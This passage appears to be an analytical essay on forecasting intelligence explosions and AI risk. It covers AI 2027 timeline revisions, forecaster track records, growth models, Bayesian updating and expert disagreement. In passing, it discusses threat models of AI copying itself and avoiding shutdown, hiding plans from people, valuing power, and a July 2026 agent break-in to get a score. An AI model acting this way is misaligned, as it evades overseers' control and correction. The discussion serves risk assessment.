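In December 2025 the team released a new model that put full coding automation 3 to 5 years later than the old one did. Most of the change came from better modeling of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. New evidence about AI mattered less, so the team was mainly correcting its own earlier reasoning.

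Several newspapers reported this as a retreat from a confident prediction of doom in 2027. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on a Guardian article, gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence and noted that Gary Marcus had called the scenario a work of fiction. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, objected that the newspapers had compared the year it previously considered most likely with a result calculated from Lifland's median settings. The table shows how the two men's own medians for AGI changed.

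| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| End of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

It's reasonable to revise a forecast when the evidence changes, but if you use evidence well, you shouldn't be able to predict the direction of your next revision, because you would already have made it. Lifland's date got earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, which suggests he was slow to accept how fast AI was progressing. The later swings in both directions are less suspicious, but they show how uncertain each date is.

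Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also graded their team's scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65 percent of the forecast pace, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. At 65 percent, events forecast for January 2027, 21 months after publication, would instead happen after 32 months, in December 2027. Superintelligence would likewise arrive in mid-2029 instead of at the end of 2027.

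The predictions behind this average varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85 percent on a standard programming test by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 percent. AI's speedup of software research, which matters most for an explosion, was also behind schedule, mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of the speedup in early 2025. METR's time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model but only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty graph, so whether that forecast counts as a hit or a miss depends on which of the two is used for comparison.

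### The shorter dates of 2026

By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that METR's time horizon was doubling faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he now thought full coding automation would require an 80 percent time horizon of one year instead of three. His forecast therefore changed both because he expected faster progress and because he lowered the threshold. In August the team added forecasts based on programmers' productivity and AI companies' revenue.

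The biggest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think an AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected AI to make human AI researchers unnecessary sooner than the others did, gave only a 50 percent chance of that happening before 2029.

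Lifland and colleagues calculate that the 1.7-fold speedup implied by METR's figures is about five months ahead of the original scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speedup by November was less than 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

To get a new date, the team kept the old model but looked only at simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold speedup. In half of those, the automated researcher arrives by February 2027. I wouldn't put much weight on that month, because a model that gave such a low probability to the present may also be wrong about what comes next. When the team also required the simulations to show a speedup of only 1.2-fold in May 2026, the predicted date moved later. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The team has several ideas about why its model failed but no firm explanation.

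Others also shortened their forecasts. In November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, Paul Christiano, who had once argued for a slow takeoff, predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. Because he warned only that a takeover could happen, a year without one wouldn't prove him wrong. Mowshowitz puts the chance that the automated researcher arrives in 2027 at somewhat less than 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

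Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the record supports the opposite conclusion. According to the original *AI 2027* chart, AI should by now be doing tasks that take people months. In real research work, agents reach an 80 percent success rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam calculates that the scenario overestimates the length of real tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. Some gap was predictable, since an expert can do some of METR's benchmark tasks up to ten times faster than the programmers METR timed, but this gap is much larger.

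By late 2026, AI was speeding up research sooner than the scenario had predicted, even though it could do far less alone. This was possible because agents that need correcting still save time. In the scenario, AI could do much longer tasks by the time it sped up research this much, so the actual speedup is weaker evidence that full automation is close than it would have been in the scenario.

### Forecasts that were too slow

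Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who takes AI risk very seriously, also seems to have underestimated the acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. If the true factor is 1.7, the gain was two to five times as large as he expected. But METR's lowest plausible figure implies a factor of about 1.2, which is within his range, so he may still prove right. He had already underestimated individual models. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he says Claude Opus 4.5 was well above his expectations, and Opus 4.6 exceeded them again even after he had adjusted them.

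People have done better when predicting test scores a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to do every human task better and more cheaply by 2030. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual best was 40.7 percent. They were much less accurate about revenue, expecting a combined annualized total of $16 billion for three leading AI companies when the figure was $30.4 billion. Respondents who expected machines this capable by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

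Even FrontierMath soon became hard to predict. When Epoch released Tier 4, its hardest set of problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The best score on the main benchmark rose from 2 to about 41 percent during 2025. At that rate, the best Tier 4 score would have reached only about 50 percent by September 2026.

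### What these records leave open

Yudkowsky's rough date has held up better than his expectations of what AI would be like. He expected AI earlier than Cotra did and once gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. But he expected people to design an AI that could quickly rewrite its own code. He didn't foresee that the leading systems would learn mainly by predicting human writing, or that more than a billion people would find them useful before they were able to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares have since applied the theory of alien values to such systems. The theory may be correct, but they can't cite the arrival of language models as one of its successful predictions.

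A good record of forecasting AI test scores is evidence that a forecaster can judge how soon AI will be able to do research. It is much weaker evidence that they can judge whether an explosion will follow, because they may only be good at extending trends, and an explosion would break those trends. The 1960 population curve also predicted well for a while before it failed. Likewise, a skeptic who badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics could still be right that research will slow down once the easy improvements run out.

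Getting the dates right would be even weaker evidence that a forecast is right about an AI's values. The AI 2027 scenario's account of what its AI wanted was mostly a guess. In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the team considered misalignment likely but had to choose a particular goal for the AI in its story. They chose an AI that comes to value things like power for their own sake, an outcome he recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

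Some of the forecasts about speed will soon be easier to judge. Anthropic predicted AGI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that this will be clearly false by the middle of that year. The tournament's next questions will be settled in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance, and experts a 9 percent chance, that Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists.

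## How much weight a forecaster should give these claims

Past accuracy doesn't settle how likely an intelligence explosion or a loss of control is, so a forecaster has to start from some probability and adjust it as evidence comes in. Much of the disagreement is over that starting probability.

### What counts as extraordinary

Thorstad argues that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and he counts among them the claim that growth will keep accelerating until machines are as far above us as we are above mice. In a footnote he explains that "extraordinary" means implausible, or having a low prior probability, which means that someone would think the claim unlikely before looking at the evidence for it.

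On that definition, the rule that improbable claims need strong evidence is true, but it doesn't help much because we still have to decide which claims are improbable. Forecasters also risk counting the same facts twice. If accelerating growth seems implausible because ideas get harder to find and resources run out, those facts have already lowered the prior. A forecaster who then lowers the probability again for each of them will be too skeptical.

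Thorstad's main reason for a low prior is that such growth would be unusual. How unusual depends on the reference class, the past cases a forecaster compares it with. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, describes two. Output per person in the richest countries has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, but the growth of the whole world economy has sped up enormously over the last 10,000 years, and explosive growth looks less unusual against that longer record.

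David Roodman, of Open Philanthropy, fitted a model to the longer record. As Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, explains, world output was about $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, which is 4 million people living on $400 a year each. By 2019 it was about $74 trillion. The early doublings probably took millennia, and the latest took 19 years. Without its random shocks and a smaller term for depreciation, the model is

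growth rate of output = s × output^B

where s sets the overall pace. In the technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman estimates B at 0.55. Each doubling of the economy then raises its growth rate by about 46 percent, so the next doubling takes about 68 percent as long, and output reaches infinity in a finite time. The median date is 2047, give or take 16 years.

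Ordinary economic theory can produce the same result, so it doesn't rest on curve-fitting alone. If an economy doubles its workers, machines and skills, its output should double. If it also doubles its technology, its output should quadruple, and it can then invest four times as much in everything, including technology. In Roodman's example, output goes from 1 to 4 to 36 in two generations.

If that pattern is real, a forecaster who expects growth to accelerate again is hardly making an extraordinary claim. But the model does worst in the periods that matter most here, underestimating growth in the nineteenth century and overestimating it since 1990. With infinite output 28 years away, the formula implies growth of about 6.5 percent a year in 2019, whereas an economy that doubles in 19 years grows by 3.7 percent a year. The model also puts the chance that output never explodes at 1 in 10^69,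 but that figure holds only if the model has the right form, which is far less certain.

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output either. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could shoot up or collapse. When his model includes natural resources that growth uses up, output explodes and then crashes.

Davidson's earlier post, *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, suggests how growth could have been steady for so long even if the theory is right. If ideas get harder to find, even steady growth needs a growing population to look for them. For most of history, more output meant more people and therefore more ideas. That feedback loop ended when richer families began having fewer children. AI that can do research would restore it, because a richer economy can buy more AI.

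The long record of world output therefore gives decent support to the claim that growth would speed up if AI could replace human researchers. It gives much less support to Bostrom's timetable of months, since the acceleration in Roodman's data took thousands of years. And because output isn't intelligence, the record can't show that machines will ever be as far beyond us in intelligence as we are beyond mice.

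People who agree on the long record can still get very different starting points from it. Roodman writes that growth has accelerated markedly at least twice, with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Since 10,000 BCE, world output has doubled about 15.5 times. The table shows the estimated chance of another such acceleration between 2027 and 2100, if accelerations come at random at their past rate.

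| | Counting years | Counting doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Past record | 2 in 12,000 years | 2 in 15.5 doublings |
| 2027 to 2100 | 74 years | 3.9 doublings at the recent pace |
| Chance of another acceleration | About 1% | About 40% |

Counting years assumes that a decade in the Stone Age offered as many chances for a breakthrough as a decade does today. Counting doublings seems more sensible, since people try more things in a larger economy, but two events are far too few to test either method.

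### The same evidence from two starting points

Suppose one forecaster starts with a 2 percent chance of an intelligence explosion and another with 20 percent. Both then see evidence that is four times likelier if an explosion is coming than if it isn't. The doubled pace at Anthropic might be evidence of this kind, for someone who thinks there was a 60 percent chance of seeing it by now if an explosion is coming and a 15 percent chance otherwise. (Those percentages are invented.) By Bayes' rule,

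new odds = old odds × 4

Quadrupling the odds raises a 2 percent chance (2 to 98) to about 7.5 percent (8 to 98), and a 20 percent chance (20 to 80) to 50 percent (80 to 80).

The two forecasters agree completely about what the evidence means, but the gap between their estimates has grown from 18 percentage points to more than 42. So a widening gap doesn't show that one of them is being stubborn. With three independent pieces of evidence this strong, they would reach 57 and 94 percent, and the gap would start to close.

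The arithmetic also shows how strong Thorstad's "extraordinary evidence" must be. To reach even odds, a forecaster who starts at 2 percent needs evidence that is 49 times more likely if an explosion will happen than if it won't, while one who starts at 20 percent needs a factor of only 4.

METR's assessment of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project's shorter timelines and the newspaper stories about both rest largely on the same measurements, so a forecaster should count them as roughly one piece of evidence. A forecaster also shouldn't give much weight to results that would be expected with or without an intelligence explosion. For example, another record on a mathematics test is nearly as likely if AI progress is merely fast and steady.

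### Whether anyone can forecast discoveries

Some philosophers would reject both starting points. In 1957 Karl Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can predict that growth scientifically, so nobody can predict the course of history. *Can we predict the future course of history* uses the internet to explain why the growth of knowledge can't be predicted. If people in 1957 had had a clear idea of how the internet would work, that idea would have been part of the knowledge of 1957 and not a future discovery.

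The physicist David Deutsch goes further. Zender quotes him as saying that no good explanation can predict even "the probability of an outcome" when new knowledge will significantly affect what happens. In *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with Joe Walker, Deutsch also opposes Bayesianism, the view that a rational person's beliefs should always take the form of probabilities. On Deutsch's view, forecasts of 2 percent and 20 percent are equally meaningless. Perone made a related complaint about the singularity in *The same old historicism, now on AI* in 2017. Perone didn't object to people imagining such a future, but did object to their presenting it as science because they had found an exponential law.

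Popper said the argument left room for economic theories that predict what will happen under certain conditions. In *Can We Predict Human Behaviour*, Masrani uses this against Brett Hall, a follower of Deutsch who considers every prediction about people a prophecy. Masrani agrees that an undated announcement of a coming singularity is a prophecy, but considers a forecast that names its conditions and a date an ordinary prediction, because people can check it.

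Forecasters can also predict how fast a field will advance without knowing what anyone will discover. Someone in 1971 who extended Moore's law to 2014 would have got the capacity of that year's chips about right, though nobody then could have described the chips themselves. The people who predicted the best FrontierMath score for 2025 to within a point didn't know how AI would solve the problems.

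Such forecasts work while discoveries keep coming at about the usual rate, and an explosion would change that rate. Popper's argument has some force here, but it supports wide uncertainty rather than a low probability. A prediction that AI research will soon peter out is also a prediction about the growth of knowledge. Zender's example of a failed prophet, the physicist Albert Michelson, expected too little progress. He said in 1894 that physicists had already found the more important laws, but relativity and quantum mechanics came within a few decades.

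### Whether governments should use the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a more practical objection. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they largely accept that people can put probabilities on unique events, but they object to governments acting on existing estimates of existential risk from AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the risk of loss of control are "feelings dressed up as numbers", because nobody has data or a theory comparable to those used for insurance or asteroid impacts. An insurer can count accidents among similar drivers. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and calculate how much dust a large one would raise. Estimates of AI risk also vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the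 AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at least a hundred times lower.

We can't use track records to judge whom to trust about very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 percent. By their calculation, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster is worse, or about a trillion with the Brier score. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record and still put a one-in-a-million risk at 1 percent, which is ten thousand times too high.

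They conclude that governments should not use such estimates to justify restricting AI development. They prefer policies that would do some good even if the risk is negligible. But they also say that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. One reader replied that people who can't estimate the risk can't know either of those things.

In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Molly Hickman (2024) asks how much restrictions would increase the risk, if they would increase it at all. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, thinks everyone who takes a position on AI policy has some estimate in mind, and that words like "negligible" hide it.

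Her own example shows the advantage of numbers, though not quite as she intended, because they let readers find a mistake in it. She imagines someone who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million, gives a 1 percent chance to an AI cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if that happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1 percent chance of raising the risk to one in a thousand already makes it at least one in 100,000. Nobody could have found the mistake if she had written "negligible" and "more concerned" instead.

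A government needs to know only whether the probability of a catastrophe is high enough for a policy to pay for itself, not the exact probability. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion and a rule would cut its probability by a hundredth (from 10 percent to 9.9 percent, for example), the rule is worth $1 trillion times the original probability. The tournament's superforecasters gave a median estimate of 2.13 percent for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity, which would make the rule worth about $21 billion. The experts' median was 12 percent, which would make it worth about $120 billion.

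A rule that costs $10 billion is worth having on either estimate, and Narayanan and Kapoor favor this kind of policy. If the rule costs $50 billion, the two groups should disagree about it. A government that rejects that rule because of its cost is in effect assuming that the risk is below 5 percent.

Narayanan and Kapoor can still argue that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. That's a reasonable principle for deciding what a government should do when in doubt, but it shouldn't lower anyone's estimate of the danger.

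### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why careful people disagree so much about AI risk. It recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, suggested some of the worried experts, and others came through the effective altruism community. For eight weeks the participants read, argued online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds about the risk by 2100. Most of those answers were due by 2030.

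*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that participants' forecasts changed little. The skeptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's went from 25 to 20 percent. Many participants said the arguments had not changed their minds. Yet each group could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap between their estimates.

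Short-term expectations explain little of the gap either. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap. That figure is an average over possible answers, so one particular result could matter much more. For example, a 10 percent chance of halving the gap and a 90 percent chance of leaving it unchanged would also average 5 percent.

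The two groups agreed on more than a reader would guess from their headline numbers. The skeptics gave a 90 percent chance, and the worried group 88 percent, that by 2100 AI would outdo people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. The skeptics also gave a 30 percent chance, and the worried group 40 percent, that AI would cause some very bad outcome in the next thousand years, such as extinction or a collapse in population or well-being. They differed most on timing. The worried group expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the skeptics expected this in 2450.

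The two groups' dates rested on different starting assumptions. The skeptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the fact that many large animals died out after people arrived. Once again, the forecasts depended in large part on the choice of reference class.

The answers of 22 people selected because they disagreed can't show what a typical expert thinks, and the project finished before most of the events in this dispute. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, the project's 2025 journal article, rightly treats it as a test of the limits of such debates. But a forecaster who has to combine the two groups' answers should put the risk at about 10 percent if each group is equally likely to be right, and at 2.1 percent (0.9 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 20) if the skeptics are 90 percent likely to be right. Even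 the lower figure is about 17 times the skeptics' own, so a forecaster who stays near 0.12 percent must be almost certain that the worried group is wrong.

### What AI researchers expect

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, mostly from leading AI companies and universities, in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, most often a shortage of computing power.

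Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement. Academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. Company staff said they had watched one skeptical argument after another fail. But people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, which have investors to impress. Academics face the opposite pressure, and one interviewee said that those who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

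So the split is weak evidence for either side. Company researchers know more about unreleased models, which should give their views some extra weight on how soon AI can automate research. Their views should get less extra weight on whether the gains would then keep growing, because nobody at the companies has seen that either.

The totals deserve little weight. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and the 157 who didn't take part may well think differently. Field alone developed the categories for sorting the answers, and Claude did some of the sorting. The interviewees' reasons are more useful, particularly their answers on what would change their minds.

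### Observations that should move a forecast

Some of the suggested milestones have already lost much of their value as tests. One professor proposed a model that could write 10,000 correct lines of code. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, and people still disagree about whether to expect an intelligence explosion. A good test must be something one side expects and the other doesn't. The table draws on the interviews, the 2023 cruxes and the main points of dispute to show how each result should move the two forecasts.

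| Observation | Chance of an explosion | Chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| AI repeatedly invents new training methods that work on large models | Up | Slightly up |
| AI becomes good at judging research ideas in fields it wasn't trained on | Up | Slightly up |
| AI does nearly all the research, and each doubling of software efficiency takes longer than the last | Sharply down | Slightly down |
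| A company's chips stop increasing, and its progress keeps accelerating | Sharply up | Up |
| An independent evaluator finds AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown | Little change | Up |
| Much more capable AI arrives by 2030 without that ability | Little change | Down |
| AI hides a plan from people for weeks with no score to gain | Little change | Sharply up |
| Safety training keeps working when AI has real power and no sign that anyone is watching | Little change | Down |

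The "slightly" entries reflect only how much time people would have to react.

The July 2026 break-in belongs somewhere near the fifth row, though people could still shut the agents down. The skeptics in the 2023 project said that real demonstrations of danger would persuade them more than theory, so by their own standard they should now be somewhat more worried. The incident is not an example of the seventh row, because the agents were trying to get a score.

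Before a result arrives, a forecaster should write down how far it would move the estimate, since almost anything can look expected afterwards. Whether outsiders would hear about the result also matters. Half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer thought companies would keep their best research models to themselves, and METR's strongest evidence about Anthropic did come from unreleased models. Suppose a forecaster thinks there's a 20 percent chance that some company already has AI that invents good training methods by itself, and a 50 percent chance that a company with such AI would announce it. Hearing no announcement should then lower the estimate to about 11 percent, and would lower it to zero only if companies always announced such AI.
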